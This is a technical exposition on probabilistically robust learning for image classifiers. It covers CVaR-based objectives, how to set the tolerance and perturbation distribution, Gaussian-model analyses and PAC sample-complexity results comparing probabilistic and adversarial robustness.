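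The step isn't concave, and their paper leaves open whether a best yes-or-no classifier always exists for it. They do prove that a best soft classifier exists within any class that contains its own limits in a suitable sense, such as neural networks with continuous activations and bounded weights. The weights must be bounded because, as $w$ grows, the one-weight network $\tanh(wx)$ approaches a jump that no finite weight produces.

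### What lies at the two ends

Bungert and colleagues also examine both ends of the tolerance's range, using the ramp and allowing every measurable classifier.

As $\rho$ goes to 0, the lowest achievable risk tends to the lowest adversarial risk, with or without the repair. This holds under mild conditions on the perturbation distribution, which the uniform distribution on a ball meets. But a classifier that minimizes the limiting risk need not minimize the adversarial risk. In one counterexample, three data points lie on a line, with weights 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5 and labels 0, 0 and 1. The first two lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and the ball around the second overlaps the ball around the third. The lowest adversarial risk is 1/5. A classifier that predicts 1 on the ball around the third point and at the second point itself also has a limiting risk of 1/5, since it is wrong only on the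 second point. But an adversary can move the first point onto the second, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 3/5.

To exclude such cases, the perturbation distribution must give positive probability to wherever the data lie. Bungert and colleagues prove that minimizers converge to adversarially robust ones under this condition. They suggest using a mixture that is half uniform on the ball and half drawn from the data inside it.

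The original and modified risks differ at the lenient end. At $\rho=1$ the original CVaR objective is the noise-averaged loss. The ramp formula can also be used with parameters above 1, where it flattens as the parameter grows. In that limit the modified risk tends to the standard risk, while the original risk tends to zero for every classifier. The original risk does not equal the standard risk at any setting. Bungert and colleagues conclude that the original formulation does not interpolate between ordinary and adversarial training, contrary to its inventors' claim. The disagreement is partly about what the lenient end should be. When Robey and colleagues describe their algorithm, they claim only that it moves from noise training to adversarial training, and CVaR does start at noise training. Their broader claim of a balance between clean and adversarial performance requires the clean loss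 in the objective, and only the modified version includes it.

The repair made little difference in experiments. Bungert and colleagues trained networks with and without it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using identical settings. On CIFAR-10, the repaired version had higher clean accuracy at tolerances of 0.3 and 0.5 (91.51% against 90.74% at 0.5) and lower accuracy at 0.01 and 0.1 (80.65% against 81.73% at 0.01).

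Bungert and colleagues also looked for the pathology in trained networks. For every CIFAR-10 image that a network misclassified, they drew 100 random perturbations and counted how many it classified correctly. The count was zero for the vast majority of images, but for some the network was right on most of the perturbations. Such images also appeared with the modified objective, and there was no strong evidence that they were rarer. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to the rough estimate of CVaR from a small sample. Their theorem also doesn't rule such images out. It covers exact minimizers at $\rho=0$, and it guarantees only that a misclassified input has *some* positive share of misclassified perturbations around it, so the network could still be right on 99 of 100.

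## Setting the tolerance and the perturbation distribution

A tolerance of 1% means 1% of the probability under some perturbation distribution $\mathfrak{r}$, so a user has to choose the two together. In their image experiments, Robey and colleagues drew perturbations uniformly from a box and tested tolerances of 10%, 5% and 1%. An application needs its own settings, which depend on what produces the perturbations, how often the system runs and how serious a failure would be.

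### When nobody chooses the perturbation

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue that many systems face noise but no attacker. For example, a self-driving car receives slightly wrong inputs because its sensors are imperfect. Guaranteeing that no damaging input exists is usually infeasible. It is also unnecessary, because the probability of the car encountering one only has to be low enough.

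*Probabilistically Robust Learning* also objects that adversarial risk doesn't account for how rare the worst perturbation is or how the model performs on all the others. Training on adversarial risk therefore favours complete robustness at some inputs, with no guarantee at the rest. The paper's example is a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where noise varies with the equipment and the hospital. One version withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans, but random noise often causes errors on the remaining 20%. Another withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, though an attacker could cause errors on many more scans than with the first. The first version has lower adversarial risk, even though the second is better for patients.

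They propose measuring the probability of error averaged over inputs and perturbations together, which is the noise-averaged risk with the 0-1 loss. This average also has a limitation, because it doesn't show how errors are distributed across inputs. An error rate of 5% could mean that every patient has a 5% chance of a wrong diagnosis, or that the diagnosis is always wrong for one patient in 20. A tolerance of 10% per input distinguishes the two cases, because no patient fails the test in the first and 5% fail in the second.

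### When someone does

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the security argument for the worst case. Attackers will turn up wherever they gain from a system's mistakes. Malware writers, for example, want a detector to pass their code, and advertisers want an ad-blocker to miss their advertisements. A defender should assume that attackers know how the defence works, since an algorithm can't be relied on to stay secret, and that they will adapt their attack to it. Rather than sample from $\mathfrak{r}$, they search for a perturbation that works and then use it every time, however improbable it is under $\mathfrak{r}$.

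The argument also applies to systems that nobody attacks. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing a failure, but a determined search may find one. If a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence that unforeseen randomness won't cause a failure either. Unlike an average over $\mathfrak{r}$, this evidence doesn't depend on having guessed the right distribution.

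Carlini and colleagues concede that an attacker limited to small changes per pixel is a poor model of most real threats, and that few people stand to make money from crashing self-driving cars. Wang and colleagues present their measure as a complement to adversarial risk. That leaves them disagreeing only about whether the probability of a failure under $\mathfrak{r}$ predicts how often the failure will happen. It does for sensor noise if $\mathfrak{r}$ is roughly right, but not for an opponent who searches for failures, whatever positive value $\rho$ takes.

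### Two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues analyse a simple model in which the gap between the two cases can be calculated exactly. Inputs of class $y=\pm 1$ follow a $d$-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean $y\mu$ and variance 1 in every direction, and a share $\pi$ of the data belongs to class $+1$. Perturbations are uniform on a Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon < m$, where $m = \|\mu\|$. The aim is to find the linear classifier with the smallest share of inputs at which more than a fraction $\rho$ of perturbations cause an error, for $\rho$ up to one half.

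1. A linear classifier answers $+1$ when $w\cdot x > c$, where $w$ is a direction of length 1. A perturbation changes the left-hand side by $w\cdot\delta$, so only its component along $w$ matters.
2. Let $v_\rho$ be the number that $w\cdot\delta$ exceeds with probability $\rho$. Because a ball is the same in all directions, $v_\rho$ does not depend on $w$. Geometrically it is the distance from the centre of the ball to a flat cut that slices off a share $\rho$ of the volume.
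3. At an input of class $+1$, the share of failures is above $\rho$ exactly when $w\cdot x < c + v_\rho$. At an input of class $-1$, it is above $\rho$ exactly when $w\cdot x > c - v_\rho$. These are also the inputs that an opponent could push over the boundary with a change of length $v_\rho$. So the probabilistic risk of a linear classifier equals its adversarial risk at the smaller radius $v_\rho$.
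4. The quantity $w\cdot x$ is Gaussian with mean $\pm w\cdot\mu$. Moving the threshold by $v_\rho$ against each class has the same effect as moving the two means towards each other by $v_\rho$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the risk is

$$\pi\,\Phi\big(c-(w\cdot\mu-v_\rho)\big)+(1-\pi)\,\Phi\big(-c-(w\cdot\mu-v_\rho)\big)$$

5. Both terms shrink as $w\cdot\mu$ grows, so the best $w$ points along $\mu$, which makes $w\cdot\mu$ equal to $m$. What remains is ordinary classification between two Gaussians with means $\pm(m-v_\rho)$. The best threshold lies where their densities, weighted by the class shares, are equal:

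$$c = \frac{q}{2(m-v_\rho)},\qquad q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Written in terms of $x$ and $\mu$, this is the classifier of their Proposition 4.1:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(x\cdot\mu\Big(1-\frac{v_\rho}{m}\Big)-\frac q2\Big)$$

Several lines of the published proof have $\rho$ where they need $v_\rho$. At $\rho=1/2$ the effective radius is zero, and the formula gives the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. At $\rho=0$ the effective radius is $\varepsilon$, and the formula gives the worst-case classifier that Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) had derived in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. They proved that their classifier has the lowest adversarial risk of all classifiers, including neural networks, whereas Proposition 4.1 compares only linear classifiers. The 2020 proof uses the fact that, among regions with a given Gaussian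 probability, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by $\varepsilon$ on all sides.

### The effective radius

In high dimensions $v_\rho$ is very small. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so a random perturbation has a length of nearly $\varepsilon$. Its squared length is spread over $d$ coordinates, at about $\varepsilon^2/d$ each, and a single coordinate is close to Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. Hence, for a fixed positive $\rho$,

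$$v_\rho\approx\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt d}$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times 32$ pixels in three colours, so $d=3{,}072$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the effective radius is about 0.042 at $\rho=0.01$ and about 0.086 at $\rho=0.000001$, so making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter only roughly doubles the effective radius. An effective radius of 0.5, half the true radius, would require a tolerance of about $10^{-194}$.

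To see what this does to accuracy, let class $+1$ have 10% of the data and class $-1$ the other 90%, with $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Then $q=\ln 9\approx 2.197$. At $\rho=0.01$ the effective radius is 0.021, and the three classifiers differ only in their thresholds:

| Classifier | Threshold $c$ | Clean error | Inputs with over 1% failures | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.10 | 7.01% | 7.17% | 12.20% |
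| Probabilistic, $\rho=0.01$ | 1.12 | 7.01% | 7.17% | 12.05% |
| Worst-case | 2.20 | 8.91% | 8.95% | 9.87% |

Robustness lowers the worst-case classifier's clean accuracy by 1.9 points, and the added errors are on the rare class. On clean data, the worst-case classifier misses 88% of that class, compared with 54% for the Bayes-optimal classifier. Under attack, it barely beats a rule that always predicts $-1$, which has an error of 10% with or without an attack.

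Probabilistic robustness barely increases clean error here, by 0.002 points at $\rho=0.01$ and about 0.01 points at $\rho=0.000001$. But the probabilistic classifier is nearly the same as the Bayes-optimal one, so it is nearly as vulnerable to attack. Both effects occur because a random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions hardly ever moves an input far in the one direction that affects its classification. Meeting the tolerance therefore requires little robustness in that direction, which is the one an attacker will use.

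Proposition 4.1 also shows that, as $d$ grows, the gap between probabilistic risk and the lowest clean error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt d$ for any positive $\rho$, but stays constant at $\rho=0$. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition and conclude that the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy vanishes in high dimensions. Two qualifications apply.

The gap compares the *probabilistic* risk of one classifier with the *clean* risk of another, so it is not by itself a loss of accuracy. When the classes are equal, $q=0$ and all three classifiers reduce to $\mathrm{sign}(x\cdot\mu)$, as Dobriban and colleagues point out for the Bayes-optimal and worst-case pair. Choosing among them then doesn't change accuracy, but the gap remains because it is between two measures of the same classifier. For $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, this classifier has a clean error of 15.9%, fails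 the 1% tolerance on 16.4% of inputs and has an adversarial error of 30.9%. When the classes are unequal, the actual increase in clean error shrinks faster than the proposition indicates, roughly as $1/d$, because the Bayes-optimal threshold minimizes clean error and a small shift away from it raises that error only slightly.

The result also depends on holding the Euclidean radius fixed as the dimension grows, whereas image experiments usually fix the maximum change per pixel. If each coordinate moves independently and uniformly by up to $r$, and the classifier weights all coordinates equally, then $w\cdot\delta$ has a standard deviation of $r/\sqrt3$ in any dimension, so the effective radius no longer shrinks. At $r=8/255$ and $\rho=0.01$, the effective radius is 0.042, while an adversary restricted to the same box can move the input by $r\sqrt d$, or 1.74 for CIFAR-10. The gap between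 random and adversarial perturbations is as large as before, but the performance lost by requiring robustness at tolerance $\rho$ does not vanish.

### The same effect in regression

Robey and colleagues prove a matching result for linear regression. Let $x$ be a standard Gaussian vector and $y=\theta_0\cdot x+z$, where $z$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The model predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and its loss is the squared error. If the clean error at an input is $e=\theta\cdot x-y$, a perturbation changes it to $e+\theta\cdot\delta$, and the added term is close to Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon\|\theta\|/\sqrt d$. For $\rho$ below one half, the quantile loss is therefore about

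$$e^2+\frac{2|e|\,\varepsilon\|\theta\|}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$$

plus terms of order $1/d$. The worst-case loss is $(|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2$. (The published formula lacks the absolute value, without which a negative error would make the quantile smaller than the clean loss.)

With $\sigma=1$, $\|\theta_0\|=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $d=3{,}072$, the true weights $\theta_0$ have a clean loss of 1, a quantile loss of about 1.03 at $\rho=0.01$ and a worst-case loss of about 2.05. Training against the worst case would shrink the weights to roughly half their length, lowering the worst-case loss to about 1.76 but raising the clean loss to about 1.23. With the 1% tolerance, the best weights are within 2% of $\theta_0$.

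### From rare failures to nearby ones

The relation between random and chosen perturbations in linear classifiers carries over surprisingly well to neural networks. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the linear case. If a linear classifier fails on a share $s$ of Gaussian perturbations with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate, the nearest failure lies at distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-s)$. This is the formula for $v_\rho$ with $\sigma$ in place of $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. On an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ has a typical length of 5.54. If the classifier fails on 1% of these perturbations, the nearest failure is at distance 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

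They then compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most test images lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors further away than predicted. In one CIFAR-10 example, 0.21% of noisy copies of an image were classified as "frog". The linear formula predicted an error at distance 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. An ordinary failure rate in noise already implies that errors are close, so adversarial examples can be explained without a strange decision boundary.

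Part of the connection is a theorem that holds for every classifier. If the share of failures in Gaussian noise is $s$, below one half, then at least half of the noisy inputs lie within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-s)$ of a failure. To keep the median distance above 0.5 with $\sigma=0.1$, the failure share would have to be below about three in ten million. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) has a similar model-independent bound for an artificial problem. The distance in the theorem is from the noisy inputs, not the clean one, so Ford and colleagues needed experiments for the clean images. The converse of the theorem does not hold. Even when random failures are rare, the closest failure can be very near the input, because a thin spike of the wrong class can come right up to it.

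Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that meeting a tolerance is little evidence of robustness to an adversary. The network they trained with CVaR met the 1% tolerance on 88.55% of test images, but its accuracy under PGD was only 0.71%.

Some threats fall between random noise and a worst-case attack, such as an attacker who can alter a sticker on a road sign but not the rest of the scene. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) analyses an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random subspace of $m$ out of $d$ dimensions. For a linear classifier, the change needed to cause an error is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one available without this restriction. Control over 1% of the dimensions brings the factor down to 10, and a change ten times the minimum can still be too small to see. Purely random noise needs a much larger factor, which *Analysis of classifiers'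 robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) puts at 15 or more for a linear example with $d=2{,}500$ and a 1% failure share. The formula for $v_\rho$ gives about 21. Partial control is therefore closer to the adversarial case than one might guess, and a uniform $\mathfrak{r}$ with a 1% tolerance would be far too lenient.

### Repeated use and the cost of a failure

A tolerance applies to a single draw. If a system meets $n$ independent perturbations, each with a failure probability of at most $\rho$, the chance of at least one failure is at most

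$$1-(1-\rho)^n$$

At $\rho=0.01$ this reaches 50% after 69 draws and 63% after 100. An attacker with no skill or gradient access could therefore defeat a model that meets the 1% tolerance by sending random variations until one works. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes the same problem for randomised defences, where repeated queries give an attacker a higher chance of success than they would against a fixed version of the same defence.

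Setting $\rho = p/n$ keeps the chance of any failure in $n$ uses below $p$, whether or not the draws are independent. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a 1% tolerance permits up to 1,080 misread pictures an hour. Keeping the expected number of failures below one in 1,000 hours would require a tolerance below one in 100 million. If a single misread picture does no harm because the next one corrects it, 1% may be adequate.

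That last judgement depends on whether the perturbations are independent. Sensor noise changes from one picture to the next, but a scratch on the lens does not. With a scratch, 100 pictures of the same scene amount to one draw from the perturbation distribution, so the chance of any failure may stay near 1% instead of rising to 63%. But a failure would then affect all 100 pictures, leaving no correct predictions to compensate for the wrong ones.

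If each failure costs $C$, the tolerated failures cost at most $n\rho C$ on average, and a user can tighten $\rho$ until the saving no longer justifies the loss of accuracy. In the Gaussian model, a very strict tolerance would almost always be best, because it reduces accuracy so little. Real networks present two problems. First, a strict tolerance is hard to check, since 100 random draws per image can't distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million. Second, the bound covers only the inputs at which the model meets the tolerance. The CVaR-trained network missed the 1% tolerance on 11.45% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its average error over random perturbations was 6.23%, and the images that met the tolerance can account for at most 0.9 points of that. For such a network, tightening the tolerance on the images that already meet it would prevent few failures, and most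 of the possible improvement would come from the images that don't.

Some failures are also worse than others. For a car, overlooking a pedestrian is far worse than braking for one who isn't there. Wang and colleagues account for this by multiplying the cross-entropy loss by a weight for each class. They tested this on MNIST with a weight of 100 for the digit 8 and 1 for the other digits, under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. On noisy test images, the ordinarily trained network's loss was several orders of magnitude higher than the noise-trained network's. The noise-trained network's final loss on noisy test images was even lower than the ordinary network's final loss on clean ones. Without noise, training with such unequal weights soon led to overfitting. A user could similarly vary the tolerance by class, allowing fewer failures where they do more harm.

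The $\rho$ that works best in training may differ from the tolerance an application requires. Robey and colleagues chose the training value by cross-validation from a list of values ranging from 0.01 to 4. Larger values tended to produce networks that met a given tolerance on more images, possibly because training is unstable when $\rho$ is small.

### Choosing the distribution

The choice of distribution can matter far more than the choice of tolerance. For the linear classifier and the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the uniform distribution in 3,072 dimensions gives an effective radius of $0.042\varepsilon$ at $\rho=0.01$. With the same ball and tolerance, the disturbance could instead always act along one line, as a change in overall brightness does, with a signed length distributed uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The effective radius is then $0.98\varepsilon$, almost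 the worst case, if the classifier depends only on that direction, and zero if the classifier ignores it. A model that passes under independent noise in each pixel may therefore fail badly when the lighting changes.

A uniform distribution on a high-dimensional ball also rarely produces small perturbations. With $d=3{,}072$, all but about one part in 10,000 of the volume lies in the outermost 0.3% of the radius, so drawing uniformly from "all changes up to $\varepsilon$" in practice means drawing changes of length very close to $\varepsilon$. Sampling smaller perturbations more often requires drawing the length separately from the direction.

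Wang and colleagues advise putting probability on every kind of perturbation that is a concern, and preferring a distribution that is too wide to one that is too narrow. They do not expect anyone to know the true distribution of disturbances. They suggest a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Cauchy, for occasional very large disturbances. For known symmetries, such as rotations of an image, they suggest a distribution built from those symmetries. On MNIST, a network trained with Cauchy noise also did reasonably well under uniform noise, which was not used in its training.

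Their CIFAR-10 results show what a wrong guess costs. The columns give accuracy on clean test images and under uniform noise of two sizes, where 0.157 corresponds to about 8/255 in pixel values:

| Training | Clean | Noise up to 0.157 | Noise up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% |
| Noise up to 0.157 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
| Noise up to 0.5 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
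| Adversarial, radius 0.157 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% |

Training with noise of a given size gave the highest accuracy under noise of that size. When the noise was three times as large as expected, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 76.0%. Training with the larger noise avoided this drop but lowered accuracy by more than four points when the noise was small, which is a drawback of the advice to err on the wide side. The adversarially trained network classified 86.1% of images correctly under the larger noise, even though it was trained on changes no larger than 0.157. This supports worst-case training when the future noise is very uncertain, even without an opponent, although this training took about six times as much computation.

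A user who is unsure which distribution to choose can also consider a set of them. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) criticizes fixing one distribution in advance, and instead learns one from data within an admissible set to get a more conservative estimate of robustness. The size of the set determines how conservative the estimate is. If the set contained every distribution on $\Delta$, the worst one would put all its probability on the most damaging perturbation of each input, and the measure would become adversarial risk again.

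Engineers who work on optimization software have reached a similar view about solutions that must still work when their inputs change. *Position Paper* (2026) accepts a high probability of success as a useful standard when exact guarantees require too much computation, provided the perturbation model is explicit and the estimate includes a statement of confidence. To judge whether a classifier that is "robust to 99% of perturbations" is robust enough, a user needs to know at least the perturbation distribution, the radius and the number of draws used for the estimate.

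## How many training examples are needed

An objective, a tolerance and a perturbation distribution define what a model should achieve on new inputs, but training can only measure success on a finite sample. A model that meets a 1% tolerance on every training image may still exceed it on most new ones. The number of training examples needed depends on the class of models and on the loss. Allowing rare failures greatly reduces this number for some classes but makes no difference for others.

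### PAC learning and the VC dimension

The usual framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives $N$ examples drawn independently from $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $\hat h$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, its risk should come within $\kappa$ of the lowest in the class $\mathcal{H}$:

$$R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R(h) + \kappa$$

Here $R$ may be the standard risk, the adversarial risk, or the share of inputs at which a model fails to meet its tolerance. The sample complexity is the smallest $N$ that suffices for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the class is PAC learnable if this number is finite for all positive $\kappa$ and $\beta$. Many results have an easier version for the realizable case, where some classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ has zero risk, and a harder version without that assumption.

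Suppose that $\mathcal{H}$ contains just $K$ classifiers. The training error of one fixed classifier is an average of independent zeros and ones, so by Hoeffding's inequality it misses the true error by more than $\kappa$ with probability at most $2e^{-2N\kappa^2}$. Adding up this probability over all $K$ classifiers shows that every training error is within $\kappa$ of its true value, with probability at least $1-\beta$, once

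$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\beta)}{2\kappa^2}$$

With $\kappa=\beta=0.05$, this gives 738 examples for one classifier and 1,847 for 256. The classifier with the lowest training error then has a true error within $2\kappa$ of the lowest true error among the classifiers. Theorists call it uniform convergence when training error is close to true error for all the classifiers at once.

Most useful classes are infinite, so we count the different labellings they produce instead of the classifiers. For example, infinitely many classifiers on a line answer $+1$ at or above some threshold $c$ and $-1$ below it, but on 1,000 points they produce only 1,001 of the $2^{1000}$ possible labellings. They can give a single point either label, but no threshold gives $+1$ to the smaller of two points and $-1$ to the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. Classifiers that answer $+1$ inside an interval and $-1$ outside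 it have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in every way but can't give $+1$ to the outer two of three points and $-1$ to the middle one.

If the VC dimension is finite, the number of labellings grows only polynomially with the number of points, and uniform convergence follows. The sample complexity of ordinary learning is then of order

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln(1/\beta)}{\kappa^2}$$

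and if the VC dimension is infinite, no finite sample is enough. Minimizing the training error achieves this rate, and it is a proper method, since it returns a member of $\mathcal{H}$. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote among several members. Standard deep learning is proper in this sense, because it fixes a network architecture and returns one setting of its weights. A result that rules out proper learners therefore concerns normal practice.

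### Where worst-case training fails

Uniform convergence depends on how many patterns of success and failure the classifiers can produce on a set of examples. For the ordinary 0-1 loss, this equals the number of labellings they can produce, since each predicted label either matches the known label or doesn't. The two numbers can differ for a robust loss, and *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that they can be arbitrarily far apart for the adversarial loss.

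The construction uses $m$ inputs with label $+1$ whose perturbation balls don't overlap. For every string $b$ of $m$ zeros and ones, the class contains one classifier $h_b$. For each $i$ with $b_i=1$, $h_b$ outputs $-1$ at a single "bad point" in the ball around input $i$. It outputs $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers share a bad point. With $m=2$ there are four classifiers: one with no bad points, one with a bad point near only the first input, one with a bad point near only the second, and one with a bad point near each.

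This class has a VC dimension of at most 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that outputs $-1$ at both and another that outputs $-1$ only at the first, but no two classifiers in the class output $-1$ at the same point. However, an adversary can defeat $h_b$ at exactly those inputs where $b_i=1$, so the class produces all $2^m$ patterns of adversarial success and failure.

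To show that every proper learner can fail, Montasser and colleagues take $3m$ inputs and keep only the classifiers that fail at exactly $m$ of them. The data are uniform on $2m$ of the inputs, and one of the remaining classifiers is robust at all of these. A learner that has seen $m$ different examples can return a classifier that is robust at all of them, but the classifier's $m$ failures are then among the $2m$ inputs that the learner hasn't seen. The learner can't tell from the sample which half of those belong to the distribution. On average, $m/2$ of the failures are at inputs that do, which gives an average adversarial risk of 1/4. Since the risk can't exceed 1, it must then be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

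A larger sample would help with this class, so the last step combines the classes for every $m$ into one and makes each classifier fail at all the inputs of the other groups. The combined class still has VC dimension at most 1, but no proper learner can learn it from any finite sample.

An improper learner can output a classifier outside the class, so on these data it can always predict $+1$, which is correct everywhere. Montasser and colleagues prove that if a class has finite VC dimension, an improper learner needs only a finite sample for any perturbation set.

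1. It takes every small subset of the training examples, of a size proportional to the VC dimension, and finds a classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ that is robust on that subset. These are the candidates.
2. It replaces each training example with all its perturbations. There may be infinitely many, but it needs only one representative of each group that all the candidates treat alike, which leaves a finite set.
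3. However one weights this finite set, some candidate has a weighted error below 1/3. Boosting, a method for combining weak classifiers, therefore yields a list of candidates of which at least 5/9 are right at every perturbed point.
4. A small random selection from the list still has a correct majority everywhere. The learner returns the majority vote of that selection.

The vote depends on only a few training examples, those in the subsets that produced the selected candidates. A rule that one can rebuild from a few examples has little room to overfit the rest. The resulting sample complexity is at most of order

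$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\mathrm{VC}^*}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{\mathrm{VC}\cdot\mathrm{VC}^*}{\kappa} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{1}{\beta}$$

The dual VC dimension $\mathrm{VC}^*$ is the VC dimension with the roles of inputs and classifiers swapped, so it is the largest number of classifiers on which suitable inputs produce every pattern of answers. It can be exponential in the VC dimension, but for linear classifiers the two are proportional. The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that any class needs exponentially many examples.

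A finite VC dimension isn't necessary either. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible classifier, only the two constant classifiers can be robust anywhere. In the realizable case, a single example is then enough to determine which one is right.

All these guarantees cover every distribution, and the impossible cases rely on very contrived classes. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), cited by Montasser and colleagues, give a more natural example. For two spherical Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, ordinary learning needs a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$, whereas adversarially robust learning needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$.

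### A class that becomes easy

Robey and colleagues adapt the construction to show that allowing rare failures can remove the extra requirement. Their Proposition 4.2 concerns the 0-1 loss. For any threshold $\rho_o$ between 0 and 1/2, there is a class $\mathcal{H}_o$ whose sample complexity is

$$N = \begin{cases}\Theta\big(\log_2(1/\rho_o)/\kappa^2\big), & \rho = 0\\[2pt] \Theta\big(1/\kappa^2\big), & \rho_o \le \rho \le 1-\rho_o\end{cases}$$

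where $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". The lower line is also the sample complexity of ordinary learning for this class.

Each bad point becomes a small region with positive probability, because a single point would have no effect on the quantile loss. The number of inputs is $m = \lceil\log_2(1/\rho_o)\rceil + 1$. For $\rho_o = 0.01$, $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$, which rounds up to 7, so $m=8$. There are $2^8=256$ classifiers, one for each string of eight bits. The ball around each input contains 128 separate bad regions, one for each string with a 1 in that input's position. Each region has probability at most $\rho_o/m = 0.00125$, so together they fill at most 16% of the ball.

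At tolerance zero, $h_b$ fails at exactly the inputs where $b_i=1$. The class therefore produces all 256 failure patterns on the eight inputs, so the VC dimension of its losses is at least 8. It is exactly 8, because a VC dimension of 9 would require 512 patterns and the class has only 256 classifiers.

Suppose the tolerance is 1% and perturbations are uniform. The ball around any input can touch at most eight bad regions of the same classifier, and these have a total probability of at most $8\times 0.00125 = 0.01$. Every classifier therefore outputs $+1$ on at least 99% of the ball, so all 256 pass if the true label is $+1$ and all 256 fail if it is $-1$.

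The problem is easy at this tolerance because all 256 losses are identical, so a learner could pick any classifier without seeing an example. Robey and colleagues give the losses a VC dimension of 1, but identical losses amount to one function, which has VC dimension 0. The order $1/\kappa^2$ is still right for sample complexity as they define it, the number of examples needed to *estimate* the lowest risk to within $\kappa$, because estimating even one classifier's risk takes that many.

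"Probabilistically robust learning: balancing average-case and worst-case performance" describes the sample complexity of probabilistic robustness as "exponentially smaller" than that of adversarial training. Its construction doesn't support this phrase, because the gap can grow without limit but only logarithmically in $1/\rho_o$, where $\rho_o$ is the tolerated share. For $\rho_o=0.01$, the VC dimension of the losses falls from $m=8$ in the worst case to at most 1 with the tolerance. By the bound for finite classes, with $\kappa=\beta=0.05$, 1,847 examples are enough in the worst case and 738 with the tolerance, a factor of 2.5. Lowering $\rho_o$ to one in a million raises $m$ only to 21, and a gap of 1,000 between the VC dimensions would need a $\rho_o$ of about $10^{-301}$.

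### A class that stays impossible

In their list of contributions, Robey and colleagues claim, without restriction, that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, disprove this as a general claim. For every tolerance $\rho \in [0, 1)$, they construct a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the quantile 0-1 loss. Their construction uses ordinary perturbations, drawn uniformly from a ball.

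Their construction uses up the tolerance in advance. The ball around each input contains a common region with probability exactly $\rho$, where every classifier in the class outputs $-1$. Every classifier therefore fails on a share $\rho$ of the perturbations, the most the tolerance allows. Each ball also contains small separate regions, one for each string $b$ with $b_i=1$, where only $h_b$ outputs $-1$. However small this region is, it pushes $h_b$'s share of failures above $\rho$.

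For $\rho=0.01$ and eight inputs, each separate region has a probability of at most $0.99/256\approx 0.0039$. Where $b_i=0$, $h_b$ fails on exactly 1% of perturbations, which is within the tolerance. Where $b_i=1$, it fails on more than 1% and at most 1.39%, which exceeds the tolerance. All 256 patterns of passing and failing therefore occur again. The common regions don't raise the VC dimension, because every classifier gives the same answer there. The rest of the argument is the same as before, with $3m$ inputs, $m$ failures per classifier and a union over all $m$. A learner free to answer $+1$ everywhere would again make no mistakes on these data.

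The two results are compatible because they are about different classes. Robey and colleagues choose a class whose bad regions all fit within the tolerance, and Raman and colleagues choose one whose bad regions just exceed it. Changing the tolerance reverses both cases. If the regions in Robey and colleagues' example have their full size of 0.125%, a tolerance of 0.1% is too small to cover even one of them, and the VC dimension of the losses is 8 again. In the eight-input class that Raman and colleagues would build for a 1% tolerance, every classifier passes at all eight inputs once the tolerance is 2%. The tolerance alone therefore doesn't determine how many examples a problem needs.

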